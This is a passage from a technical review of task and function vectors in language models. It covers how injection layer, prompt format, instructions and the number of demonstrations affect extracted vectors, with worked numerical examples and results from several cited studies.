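If the hypothesis holds, θ changes the score of "positive" by $u_{\text{pos}} \cdot W\theta$, where $u_{\text{pos}}$ is the row of the output matrix for that word. The vector that raises the combined score of both labels most for its length therefore points along

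$$W^\top (u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}})$$

Haolin Yang and colleagues scaled this vector to the length of the learned one and injected it at the same layer. At most layers, accuracy was about the same as with the learned vector.

This is better evidence than the quality of the fit. The noisy versions are all centred on θ, and almost any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, but the constructed vector doesn't have to be close to θ.

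The test is also limited because the constructed vector raises "positive" and "negative" together, without indicating which is correct. A fixed $W$ also predicts the same change in the final state for every review. This can work on SST-2 for the reason in the table above, but it can't describe how one vector produces a different antonym for each word. The result therefore shows that later layers can raise a set of labels roughly linearly, and Todd and colleagues' conclusion may still hold for antonyms.

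### Rotation and stretch

To see why early and late vectors look so different, Haolin Yang and colleagues split the fitted matrix into two factors:

$$W = Q \Sigma$$

This is the polar decomposition. Σ stretches or shrinks a vector by different amounts along perpendicular axes, and $Q$ then rotates the result without changing its length. (Strictly, $Q$ can also include a reflection.)

Imagine hidden states with two numbers, where the score of the right labels depends only on the second. Let the layers after an early injection have

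$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An early vector (2, 0) has no label component. Σ stretches it to (6, 0), and $Q$ turns it by 90 degrees to (0, 6), so it raises the label score by 6. After a late injection, suppose that the remaining layers don't rotate anything and only triple the second number. The results are then:

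| Vector | Final state change, early injection | Final state change, late injection |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 6) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 6) |

Each vector works at one layer and fails at the other. The vector (2, 0) fails at the later layer because it is added after the layers that would have rotated it, and this failure requires no nonlinear computation. The late drop in accuracy is therefore weaker evidence for nonlinearity than Todd and colleagues suggest. Their better evidence is that the same vector produces different answers for different queries.

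The fitted matrices for SST-2 show this pattern. Applying only $Q$ to the learned vectors aligned them much more closely with the label words, especially in early layers. Early vectors that had decoded to random words then decoded to task-related ones. The angle between θ and $Q\theta$ shrank with depth, so the matrix mostly stretches late vectors.

The hidden states changed in a similar way. They began to favour the correct label several layers after an injection at layer 8 of 32, but aligned with the label words immediately after an injection at layer 24.

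Haolin Yang and colleagues conclude that these results challenge the idea of a critical depth beyond which a model can't use an injected vector. Extracted vectors do perform worse past a certain depth, so it makes sense to inject them earlier. But the layers alone can't explain the drop, since a vector trained for a late layer can still work there. We should still expect some limit even for learned vectors on tasks where the answer depends on the query in a complicated way, because the model needs enough remaining layers to work out the answer.

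### Does the task always have a fixed place?

Choosing a layer to read assumes that the task is concentrated in one layer. Liu Yang and colleagues tested this by training small transformers from scratch, mainly on linear regression. Each regression prompt pairs inputs $x$ with outputs $w^\top x$, and the task is the hidden weight vector $w$.

In a three-layer model, they found a usable task vector, most often in the second layer. Injecting it gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, but the error was lower still when the model saw demonstrations. In models with four or more layers, the task information was usually spread over several layers, and none stood out. They suggest that a deeper model may be able to solve the regression in one pass, without first storing an estimate of $w$.

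The best layer also depended on the task. When the output was $\sin(w^\top x)$, a six-layer model mostly encoded the task in its third layer. For a modular arithmetic task, the best layer was near the end.

Liu Yang and colleagues therefore propose a training loss that makes the vector form at a layer chosen in advance. Let $P_i$ be a prompt with $i$ demonstrations and the next input $x_{i+1}$, and let $\tau_i$ be the hidden state at the chosen layer after the $i$th demonstration. For a task $f$, training minimizes

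$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[ \ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\, \tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary error with demonstrations. For the second term, the model receives only a new input and the injected state $\tau_i$. The gradient flows back through $\tau_i$ into the few-shot run, so the model learns to store in that state whatever it needs to process the new input.

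Task vectors from eight-layer models were almost useless with ordinary training. The new loss brought them close to few-shot performance when the chosen layer was in the middle or later, but not when it was near the start. It left performance with demonstrations about the same.

The new loss also made some models more robust. In the arithmetic task, the models performed much better when the rule changed partway through the prompt. On linear regression, the loss helped only slightly with unfamiliar prompts.

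This method has to be part of training, so it can't be used to extract a vector from an existing language model. The largest models in these experiments had only eight layers, so it is unclear how well the method would work in larger ones. But the results suggest that where a task vector forms depends partly on training, not just on the architecture.

### What does it cost to choose a layer?

For an existing model, the layer is usually chosen by trying every layer on labelled queries. One few-shot run provides the hidden states of all layers, but testing them requires a separate run for each query and layer. With 50 queries and 32 layers, that is 1,600 runs, though each is short and can reuse the computation below the injection layer.

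The need for extra labels is often the bigger drawback. If a vector is extracted from ten demonstrations but its layer is chosen using 50 more labelled pairs, the result depends on 60 labelled examples. Ordinary prompting doesn't need the extra pairs, and a learned vector could use them as training data. The one-third rule needs no extra labels for a new task, but the layer it gives may be a poor one.

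Selection also biases the score if researchers choose and evaluate the layer on the same queries. Suppose that eight layers all have a true accuracy of 60%. With 50 queries, the standard error of each measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of eight would be about 1.4 standard errors too high on average, so the reported accuracy would be around 70%. With 1,000 queries, it would be around 62%. The real bias is probably smaller because all layers face the same queries and their errors are correlated.

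A separate test set removes this bias. Cai and colleagues chose the layer for their last-token baseline by test accuracy, which favours the baseline.

Comparisons can also be unfair when one method gets more tuning than another. Brumley and colleagues tuned in-context vectors for each task but not function vectors. Their ablation shows that function vectors would have done better on the behavioural tasks with a different placement. The 21.36% gain probably overstates the improvement somewhat, since it is the best result among several placements.

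## How much does the prompt format change the vector?

A function vector extracted with one prompt format usually still works in another, but the vectors a model produces for the same task in two formats can be almost unrelated. A vector that works in a new format is therefore not necessarily similar to the one that format would produce.

### New templates

Todd and colleagues extracted their function vectors from prompts in the "Q: … A:" layout. To see whether the vectors depend on it, they added them to GPT-J prompts in 20 other templates, such as "question: fast answer:", "x: fast f(x):" and "fast →". These are the average accuracies over their six main tasks:

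| Prompt | No vector | Function vector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, original template | 39.1% | 90.8% | 51.7 points |
| Shuffled labels, 20 new templates | 32.3% | 76.2% | 43.9 points |
| Zero-shot, original template | 5.5% | 57.5% | 52.0 points |
| Zero-shot, 20 new templates | 6.2% | 40.0% | 33.8 points |

The vectors keep 85% of their gain on shuffled-label prompts but only 65% on zero-shot ones. This makes sense because only the shuffled-label prompts show what an answer looks like in the new template.

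The zero-shot results also vary widely around their average. The standard deviation is 16.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the original template, so a template one standard deviation below the average would reach only about 23%. Todd and colleagues call function vectors robust to the form of the input, which is fair on average but may not hold for a particular template. All 20 templates put a short input before a short output, so the test covers different labels and punctuation but not different kinds of question.

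### Natural sentences

In a harder test, the same researchers put the query word into an ordinary sentence and let GPT-J continue. They added the antonym vector at the last token of the sentence and at each token the model generated. The antonym appeared in at most 2.7% of the continuations without the vector, and in 46% to 68% with it, depending on the sentence. With the vector, GPT-J gave an antonym 52.7% of the time even after "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", where an antonym is wrong.

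These figures are about as high as the vector's 48.2% on ordinary zero-shot prompts, but they were scored more leniently. An answer counts as correct if the antonym appears anywhere in the first five tokens, whereas in the zero-shot test only the first token counts.

The vector for English-to-French translation sometimes made GPT-J continue in French after translating the query word. For example, it followed a sentence about the word "link" with "lien" and then more French text. So the vector seems to encode the language of the answer as well as the relation between input and output.

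Brumley and colleagues applied both function vectors and in-context vectors to prompts written as natural sentences, using Llama 2-Chat 7B and four tasks (antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalization). Both were generally less accurate on these prompts than on question-and-answer prompts. Function vectors still did considerably better than no vector on all four tasks, while in-context vectors kept their effect on some tasks but had little or no effect on others.

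### Reformatting the pairs for in-context vectors

In-context vectors were also sensitive to format at the extraction stage. Brumley and colleagues first tested them on capitalization with the original kind of pair, in which one text is only the input and the other is only the output. Accuracy was 25.9%, slightly below the model's 28.8% with no vector.

They then rewrote the pairs so that, for "hot" and "cold", the unwanted text is "Q: hot, A:" followed by a random string of one to five words, and the wanted text is "Q: hot, A: cold". Accuracy on capitalization rose to 66.5% with these pairs, compared with 97.1% for a function vector.

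The new pairs probably help because both texts contain the question. The difference is then between a correct answer to "hot" and an irrelevant one, so opposite pairs such as (hot, cold) and (cold, hot) no longer have to cancel. Averaging over many pairs should largely remove the effect of the particular words, leaving what the model's states have in common when an answer fits its question.

Another possible reason is that the new pairs look like the test prompts. Brumley and colleagues conclude that in-context vectors overfit to the style of their demonstrations, which would also explain the losses in natural sentences.

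### Does the same task give the same vector?

All of these tests apply a vector extracted from one format to prompts in another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, instead extracted vectors for the same task from several formats and compared them. They used Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) on seven tasks, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, translation, past tense, plurals, naming a word's category and naming the effect of a cause.

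Each task had 50 prompts in each of three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. A multiple-choice prompt lists four lettered options for each query and ends with an opening bracket, after which the model has to give the letter.

The researchers ranked attention heads by causal mediation, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged each head's effect over all three formats. Every function vector therefore sums the outputs of the same heads, so two vectors can differ only if those outputs differ.

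In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same task had a cosine similarity close to zero. Vectors from the same type of format had an average similarity of 0.90, apparently even when the tasks differed. A vector's direction therefore depended much more on the format than on the task.

Opiełka and colleagues found that the vectors still grouped by format when the model answered multiple-choice prompts with the word itself instead of a letter. So the grouping doesn't arise only because multiple-choice answers are usually letters and open-ended answers are words.

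### Choosing heads for stable outputs

They also looked for heads whose outputs reflect the task regardless of format, with a method from neuroscience called representational similarity analysis. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Record the head's output at the last token of all 1,050 prompts.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts.
3. Mark each pair with 1 if the prompts share a task and 0 if not, whatever their formats.
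4. Calculate the rank correlation between the similarities and the marks.

Here is an invented example with two heads and four prompts:

| Pair of prompts | Same task | Similarity, head 1 | Similarity, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms open-ended, antonyms multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Plurals open-ended, plurals multiple choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Antonyms open-ended, plurals open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
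| Antonyms multiple choice, plurals multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Antonyms open-ended, plurals multiple choice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Antonyms multiple choice, plurals open-ended | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Head 1, which responds to the task, scores 1, and Head 2, which responds to the format, scores −0.5. Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and call the sum a concept vector. The score uses only the similarities and the task labels, so a head can rank first without affecting the model's answer.

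The heads with the best scores were mostly not the ones that causal mediation selects. The two top-five lists had no head in common in any of the four models, and the top-20 lists shared between zero and four. The two properties are still somewhat related, since the top-100 lists in Llama 3.1 8B shared 28 heads, whereas two random lists would share about 10.

### What each vector does when injected

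Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector using prompts with three examples of one task, such as antonyms, followed by two English-to-French translation examples and a query. Without an added vector, the model tends to continue translating. They added a vector for the first task at the last token.

For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the first part of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most from each vector:

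| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su" and "dou", which begin French antonyms, +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

Across all tasks, function vectors had a larger effect than concept vectors when the prompt formats matched, but concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts did, so function vectors seem to contain a general signal for answering in a foreign language.

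However, concept vectors can't replace demonstrations, because they have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They appear to strengthen a task the model has already inferred from the prompt. The mixed prompts include three antonym pairs from which the model can infer the task, while "fast →" alone includes none. Finding the heads that represent a task most consistently is therefore not a good way to find a vector that makes the model perform it.

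### How can a vector transfer and still depend on the format?

Suppose that a function vector has three numbers. The first is large in open-ended prompts, the second is large in multiple-choice prompts, and the third depends on the task:

| Task | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | (10, 0, 2) | (0, 10, 2) |
| Plurals | (10, 0, −2) | (0, 10, −2) |

The two antonym vectors have a cosine similarity of 4/104, or about 0.04, although their task parts are identical. The two open-ended vectors have a similarity of 96/104, or about 0.92, although their tasks differ. Llama 3.1 70B shows roughly this pattern.

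If later layers read the task from the third number, either antonym vector can make the model give antonyms. Whether the model does so depends on how much the format part of the vector interferes. Todd's 20 templates are all open-ended, so the format part of an open-ended vector mostly suits them, but a multiple-choice vector pushes the model towards starting its answer with an opening bracket.

Low similarity doesn't rule out a shared representation of the task. As the example shows, the cosine can be low when the vectors share a small task part but have large, different format parts. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared representation would lie along consistent directions and show up in the cosine, so the vectors must encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". A better test would subtract each format's average over all tasks before comparing the vectors. In the example,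 this leaves (0, 0, 2) for antonyms in both formats.

They repeated the comparison with only the three heads that rank in the top ten for every format, and the vectors were still nearly orthogonal. But a single head's output can also mix task and format information, so the same objection applies.

Another of their experiments suggests that there is a shared part. They took each head's average output from correct prompts in one format and used it to replace that head's output in a corrupted prompt of another format. These are the largest average effects of any single head in Llama 3.1 70B:

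| Source of the output | Prompt it went into | Rise in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 41 points |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended English | 23 points |
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 22 points |
| Multiple choice | Open-ended French | 12 points |
| Open-ended English | Multiple choice | 2 points |
| Open-ended French | Multiple choice | 1 point |

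When answering an open-ended prompt, the model can evidently use the output that a head produces in a multiple-choice prompt. The reverse hardly works, perhaps because a multiple-choice prompt also requires the model to find the right option and its letter. In all six cases, the most influential heads overlapped with the usual function-vector heads and with none of the concept-vector heads.

This can be reconciled with the opening bracket in the "salty" example. Replacing one head's output leaves the other heads to set the format, whereas the injected vector was a sum over five heads, multiplied by 10, which would multiply the format part as well.

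### Vectors from instructions

A prompt can also specify a task without any examples, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from such instructions in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

They had to change Todd's procedure because an instruction has no labels to shuffle. For each task, they did the following:

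1. Have a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, write many instructions, and keep the five that give the highest accuracy.
2. Average each head's output at the last token over 100 prompts that the model answers correctly with these instructions.
3. Replace the instruction with uninformative text. They used three kinds: random tokens, passages from Wikipedia and instructions for other tasks, chosen to be about as long and as probable as the original.
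4. Insert each head's average into these prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The remaining steps are the same as for demonstrations, with 20 heads per vector. The experiments covered 50 of the tasks in Todd's collection and 12 models, mostly from the Llama family.

In the best models, the instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 7.7% zero-shot and 85.1% with instructions, so a vector that reached 50% would recover a little over half of the gain from instructions. Demonstration vectors did better on shuffled-label prompts than instruction vectors did on zero-shot prompts. Both kinds did worse when the prompt types were swapped, and accuracy dropped more for the instruction vectors.

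Task vectors from demonstrations and from instructions mostly use different heads. They share 7 of their top 20 heads in the two versions of Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. This is still well above chance, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average. In these four models, the average effect of a top-20 demonstration head is also 2.2 to 4.8 times that of a top-20 instruction head.

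Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads from one kind of prompt with the outputs from the other. Both combinations did worse than the normal vectors, but using instruction heads with demonstration outputs mostly hurt performance less than the reverse. Instruction heads therefore seem to play some role with demonstrations, and to be more useful there than demonstration heads are with instructions.

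Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than either alone, except in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the vectors contain different information, but adding two also makes the injection stronger. In some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so the extra strength explains part of the gain.

The instruction vectors were also more effective when they came from models trained to follow instructions. In three base models, injecting the vector from the instruction-trained version raised accuracy almost to that version's level. The base models could apparently carry out the task once they had the vector, but were worse at forming it from an instruction.

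### Separators and token positions

The last token of a prompt is usually a separator such as an arrow or a colon. Todd's 20 templates change the separators and the words around them together, so the results can't isolate the separator's effect.

The effect should depend on how the vector is injected. Replacement removes all information about the original separator at its position, while addition keeps that information. State vectors fall in between because they replace the attention outputs but keep the separator's input embedding. They match the last-token task vector exactly only if both prompts end in the same separator.

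In tests by Haolin Yang and colleagues, task vectors were almost useless when both extracted and applied at the fourth token of the prompt. If the researchers counted from the start of the few-shot prompt, as their description suggests, that token usually comes before the end of the first demonstration, so its activations can't yet reflect the task.

Using the last five tokens hurt the last-token task vector much more than the function vector. In a short prompt, the last five tokens include the query, so replacing all five hidden states of "fast →" with those of "tall →" would erase "fast". Adding function vectors leaves it in place. This could explain much of the difference, at least on the tasks with one-word inputs.

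Neither experiment shows what would happen if we read a vector at the last arrow and added it to an earlier token. The vector could then affect the answer only through heads that attend from the last token to the earlier one. Learned task vectors work at the fourth token, so this route exists, but an extracted vector may not be suited to it.

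## How many demonstrations and prompts does an estimator need?

A ten-shot function vector can draw on up to 1,000 demonstrations, because Todd and colleagues average over 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each. A ten-shot state vector uses only the ten demonstrations in its single prompt. The number of shots is therefore a poor measure of how much data a method needs.

The number of demonstrations per prompt limits what the model can infer in a single run. The number of prompts is the number of runs the estimator averages. Some methods also need labelled examples to choose a layer or rank attention heads, and fitted vectors need training queries, with or without answers.

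The table gives typical values. Some come from Kwon and colleagues, who re-ran several of the extraction methods:

| Estimator | Demonstrations per prompt | Prompts averaged | Labelled examples for selection | Training queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token task vector | 30 in tests by Kwon and colleagues | 1 | 32 in the same tests, for the layer | None |
| Function vector | 10 | 100 | 25 shuffled-label prompts per task, for the heads | None |
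| In-context vector | None; each text runs alone | 5 pairs of texts | None | None |
| State vector | 10 | 1, with seven arrows averaged | Development set (32 in tests by Kwon and colleagues) | None |
| Implicit in-context learning (I2CL) | 1 | 5 per class | None | The same demonstrations, with labels |
| Learnable in-context vector (LIVE) | 32 | New prompt at each training step | None | 8,000 with answers |
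| Learned task vector (antonyms) | None | None | 160, to decide when to stop | 240 with answers |
| Linear task vector | 30 | One fixed set of demonstrations | None for each new task | 256 without answers |

### More prompts or longer prompts?

Suppose one number in the hidden state measures how strongly the model has recognized the task, and it settles at 10 with many demonstrations. With three demonstrations it averages 7 across prompts, and with ten it averages 9. The values for individual prompts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 4, because the prompts have different demonstrations and dummy queries.

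If we average $m$ independent prompts, the typical distance from 10 is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}}$$

where $b$ is the bias (3 or 1) and σ is the standard deviation of a single prompt. The random part shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, and the bias doesn't shrink at all:

| Prompts averaged | Random error | Total error, 3 demonstrations each | Total error, 10 demonstrations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
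| 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

Four ten-shot prompts (40 demonstrations) give a better estimate here than 100 three-shot prompts (300 demonstrations). Averaging also preserves anything else that all the prompts share, such as their layout.

The random error only falls this fast if the prompts are independent. Reordering the same eight examples into 50 prompts can cancel the effects of order, but not the effect of having drawn those eight. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation ρ, the random part of the squared error is

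$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)$$

With ρ = 0.25 and σ = 4, the random error never falls below 2, however many prompts we average.

### How demonstrations combine within one prompt

Function vectors are normally averages over many prompts, which hides what each demonstration contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied function vectors from single prompts instead. They used six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, ten single-word tasks, and prompts with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations. Their method works as follows:

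1. Choose attention heads by causal mediation, and add up their outputs at the last token of one prompt. This gives the full vector $v$.
2. Run the prompt again with a mask that lets the last token attend only to demonstration $i$ and the query. This gives a vector $v_i$ for that demonstration.
3. Find the weights that bring $\sum_i w_i v_i$ as close as possible to $v$, using the same weights for a whole batch of prompts.

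A result of this kind is almost automatic for a single head, because the head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If a head gives 25% of its attention to a demonstration with $v_1 = (2, 0)$ and 75% to one with $v_2 = (2, 4)$, its output is (2, 3). But these weights differ between heads and between prompts, and the mask can also change what the last token attends to, so one set of weights was not guaranteed to fit many prompts.

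On Gemma 2 2B, the weighted sums had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vectors and explained at least 87.5% of their variance. To check that this wasn't an artifact, Wang and colleagues scrambled the coordinates of the vectors and flipped signs at random, and the similarity fell to nearly zero. When they instead swapped the per-demonstration vectors between prompts, the similarity was still often around 0.80 to 0.85, so different demonstrations of a task must produce quite similar vectors. This helps explain why a function vector from a single prompt can work.

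When injected into zero-shot prompts, the weighted sums also recovered most of the full vector's accuracy. In a smaller test with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, they reached between 82% and 112% of that accuracy. Each vector was injected at its own best layer and strength, so the comparison tests the sum's direction more than its length. Taking the best of many settings also adds noise, which may be why one ratio is above 100%.

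### Clear demonstrations count for more

Some demonstrations fit more than one task. "Make → made" can only be past tense, but "let → let" could also be copying. Wang and colleagues built five tasks with such mixtures and compared a normal run with an isolated one, in which demonstrations can't attend to each other or exchange information with the query. These are the fitted weights for five-shot prompts on Gemma 2 2B. In the past-tense prompts, only the second and fourth demonstrations are clear:

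| Task | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, isolated | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Capitals, normal | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Past tense, isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, normal | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

In the normal past-tense run, the two clear demonstrations account for more than three quarters of the total weight. We can convert such weights into an effective number of demonstrations, with the usual formula for a weighted average:

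$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This gives 4.6 for capitals and 3.0 for past tense in the normal runs, so the past-tense average is noisier than one over five equally weighted demonstrations. It is probably also less biased, because "let → let" pulls the vector towards copying. The formula assumes that the per-demonstration vectors are independent and equally noisy, which is only roughly true, since later demonstrations can attend to earlier ones.

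The attention weights show the same preference. In ten-shot past-tense prompts with three clear demonstrations, those three received 32% of the attention to demonstrations in the isolated run and 61% in the normal run. On ordinary tasks, attention was spread almost evenly. For example, with ten demonstrations of the capitals task, the attention-weighted average position was 5.44, compared with 5.5 for equal weights.

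Part of the preference exists before the demonstrations interact. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector from the last token with a key vector from each earlier token. In the isolated run, when Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous demonstrations with keys from clear ones, the preference disappeared and attention again depended mostly on position.

They then tested why function vectors improve when demonstrations can interact. The interaction could change where the heads attend, through the queries and keys, or what they collect there, through the values (the vectors that a head adds up). Let $F(a, b)$ be the accuracy of the injected vector, where $a$ is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal run and 0 if they come from the isolated run, and $b$ does the same for the values. The contribution of attention is its average effect over both settings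 of the values:

$$\phi_{\text{QK}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

Suppose the accuracies are $F(0,0) = 30\%$, $F(1,0) = 50\%$, $F(0,1) = 35\%$ and $F(1,1) = 60\%$. Attention then contributes 22.5 points of the 30-point gain, and the values contribute the other 7.5.

For tasks with ambiguous demonstrations, attention contributed at least 5 points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, task and prompt design, and the values contributed that much in 56. On ordinary tasks, each contributed less than 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations. So interaction between demonstrations mostly helps by directing attention to the clear ones, and it often matters little when all of them are clear.

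Another test replaced either the demonstrations or the query with unrelated text when computing the last token's query vector. On most ambiguous tasks, replacing the demonstrations did more damage, so the last token seems to need information from the demonstrations to find the clear ones. The exception was capitalization, where replacing the query did more damage.

These results come from simple word tasks designed to be ambiguous, but they suggest that two or three well-chosen demonstrations can be more useful than several additional ambiguous ones.

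### Why short prompts can give a different vector

In the first example, three-shot prompts gave a weaker version of the right vector. They can also give a vector that points partly towards another task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, make this precise by defining a task vector as a limit. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $\mu_t$ is its mean over all tasks, the vector for task $k$ is

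$$\theta_k = \lim_{t \to \infty} \big(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \text{task } k] - \mu_t\big)$$

In practice, they estimate it by averaging over 1,024 sequences per task. Before the limit, they propose that the hidden state is approximately

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu$$

where $\nu$ depends on the current token. The weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are positive or zero, add up to 1, and track how probable each task is given the context so far.

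Imagine a model that knows only antonyms, synonyms and plurals. The three task vectors sum to zero, because each is measured from the common mean. After a few antonym pairs, the weights might be 0.6 for antonyms and 0.2 for each of the others. The task part of the state is then

$$0.6\,\theta_{\text{ant}} + 0.2\,(\theta_{\text{syn}} + \theta_{\text{plu}}) = 0.4\,\theta_{\text{ant}}$$

This is the antonym vector at 40% of its full length, so injecting it at 2.5 times the strength would correct it. But if the demonstrations rule out plurals and leave a weight of 0.4 on synonyms, the result is $0.6\,\theta_{\text{ant}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{syn}}$. Changing the strength can't remove the synonym part, and averaging over more prompts of the same length only gives a more precise estimate of this mixture.

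Yan and colleagues tested the idea mainly on small transformers trained on artificial sequences, such as rolls of one of three biased dice. The weights closely followed the true probability of each die given the rolls so far. By the last position, the identity of the die and the latest roll explained at least 97.5% of the variance in the hidden states at every layer. They explained less at early positions, where the state depends more on the particular rolls. Replacing the weights with random ones moved the model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture of dice, so the weights affect the output.

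Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern with lists of statements by one of three personas. As the list grew from 0 to 128 statements, the weight on the right persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Hidden states for Todd's word tasks also moved towards the right task vector as demonstrations accumulated, in nearly all of the 12 pretrained models examined. However, the evidence from pretrained models is only observational.

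The limit doesn't always exist. In an artificial language with balanced brackets, the hidden state kept depending on the whole bracket history, so there was no stable vector to estimate. For tasks unlike those in training, the hidden states lay mostly outside the span of the known task vectors.

How does this fit with the additive picture from Wang and colleagues? Suppose each antonym pair, taken alone, gives weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging five such states still gives 0.6 for antonyms. But if the pairs are independent evidence, each makes antonyms three times as likely relative to either alternative, and five of them should raise the probability to

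$$\frac{3^5}{3^5 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.99$$

So if hidden states follow these probabilities, some of the increase in confidence must come from interaction between demonstrations or from other parts of the model. The two studies can't settle this because one examined the outputs of selected heads and the other examined whole hidden states. But this possibility suggests a limitation of methods that process each demonstration separately, such as I2CL. More demonstrations make their averages more stable without making any single reading more confident.

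### Accuracy with 10, 30 and 50 demonstrations

Kwon and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for five estimators on Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are averages over eight classification datasets, where the zero-shot accuracy is 63.5%:

| Method | 10 | 30 | 50 | Share of few-shot gain recovered, 10 | Share recovered, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 81.8% | 82.7% | 85.0% | – | – |
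| Linear task vector | 74.9% | 75.5% | 77.1% | 62% | 63% |
| State vector | 70.5% | 70.4% | 69.6% | 38% | 28% |
| Last-token task vector | 70.0% | 70.8% | 69.4% | 35% | 27% |
| Function vector | 66.3% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 16% | 15% |
| I2CL, default coefficients | 66.1% | 66.4% | 66.5% | 14% | 14% |

The model itself gets better with more demonstrations, but the four extracted vectors barely change. Going from 10 to 50 demonstrations therefore lowers the share of the few-shot reference that state vectors and last-token vectors recover. The linear task vector improves along with the model, so its share stays almost constant. It is fitted to the few-shot states, so better few-shot states give it a better target.

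On these datasets, something other than the number of demonstrations seems to limit the extracted vectors most. This may not be true everywhere, since Li, Liu and colleagues found that state vectors improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100 when they split the examples into groups and combined the results. The I2CL figures are also for the uncalibrated version, so they don't measure how much calibration would improve with more labelled data.

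More labelled data for the other steps helped three methods a little. Kwon and colleagues repeated the 30-demonstration test with a shared pool of 256 queries, and let every method except the linear task vector use the labels. State vectors rose from 70.4% to 72.6%, last-token vectors rose from 70.8% to 72.3%, and function vectors gained 0.3 points. Uncalibrated I2CL didn't change. In the original test, the three methods that improved used 32 labelled examples to choose a layer, so the gains may come from choosing better layers.

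### How many queries does the regression need?

The linear task vector has a second sample size, the number of unlabelled queries used to fit its matrix:

| Queries | Accuracy | Divergence from few-shot predictions ($d_{\text{NTP}}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72.2% | 0.229 |
| 128 | 74.7% | 0.178 |
| 256 | 75.2% | 0.147 |

With 64 queries, the method recovers about 45% of the few-shot gain, compared with 61% for 256. This is probably because each predicted shift is a weighted sum of the measured ones, so with 64 queries it can vary in at most 64 directions, while the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. A user with a handful of unlabelled inputs would therefore get worse results than the headline figures. Going from 128 to 256 queries keeps reducing the divergence but adds only half a point of accuracy, because small errors in the probabilities often don't change which label is most probable.

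### Variation between samples of the same size

Brumley and colleagues tried different numbers of demonstrations for in-context vectors, but they don't report how accuracy changes with the number. Such a comparison might have been hard to interpret, because their results varied so much between sets of the same size. A trial with five pairs could differ from one with ten mainly because of which pairs were drawn, so measuring the effect of sample size requires several random sets at each size.

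Function vectors can be unstable too, even when averaged over 100 prompts. Brumley and colleagues report that on detoxification with Llama 2 7B, 40.5% of outputs were acceptable with a function vector, with a spread of 33.1 points across random seeds. Without a vector, 67.2% were acceptable.

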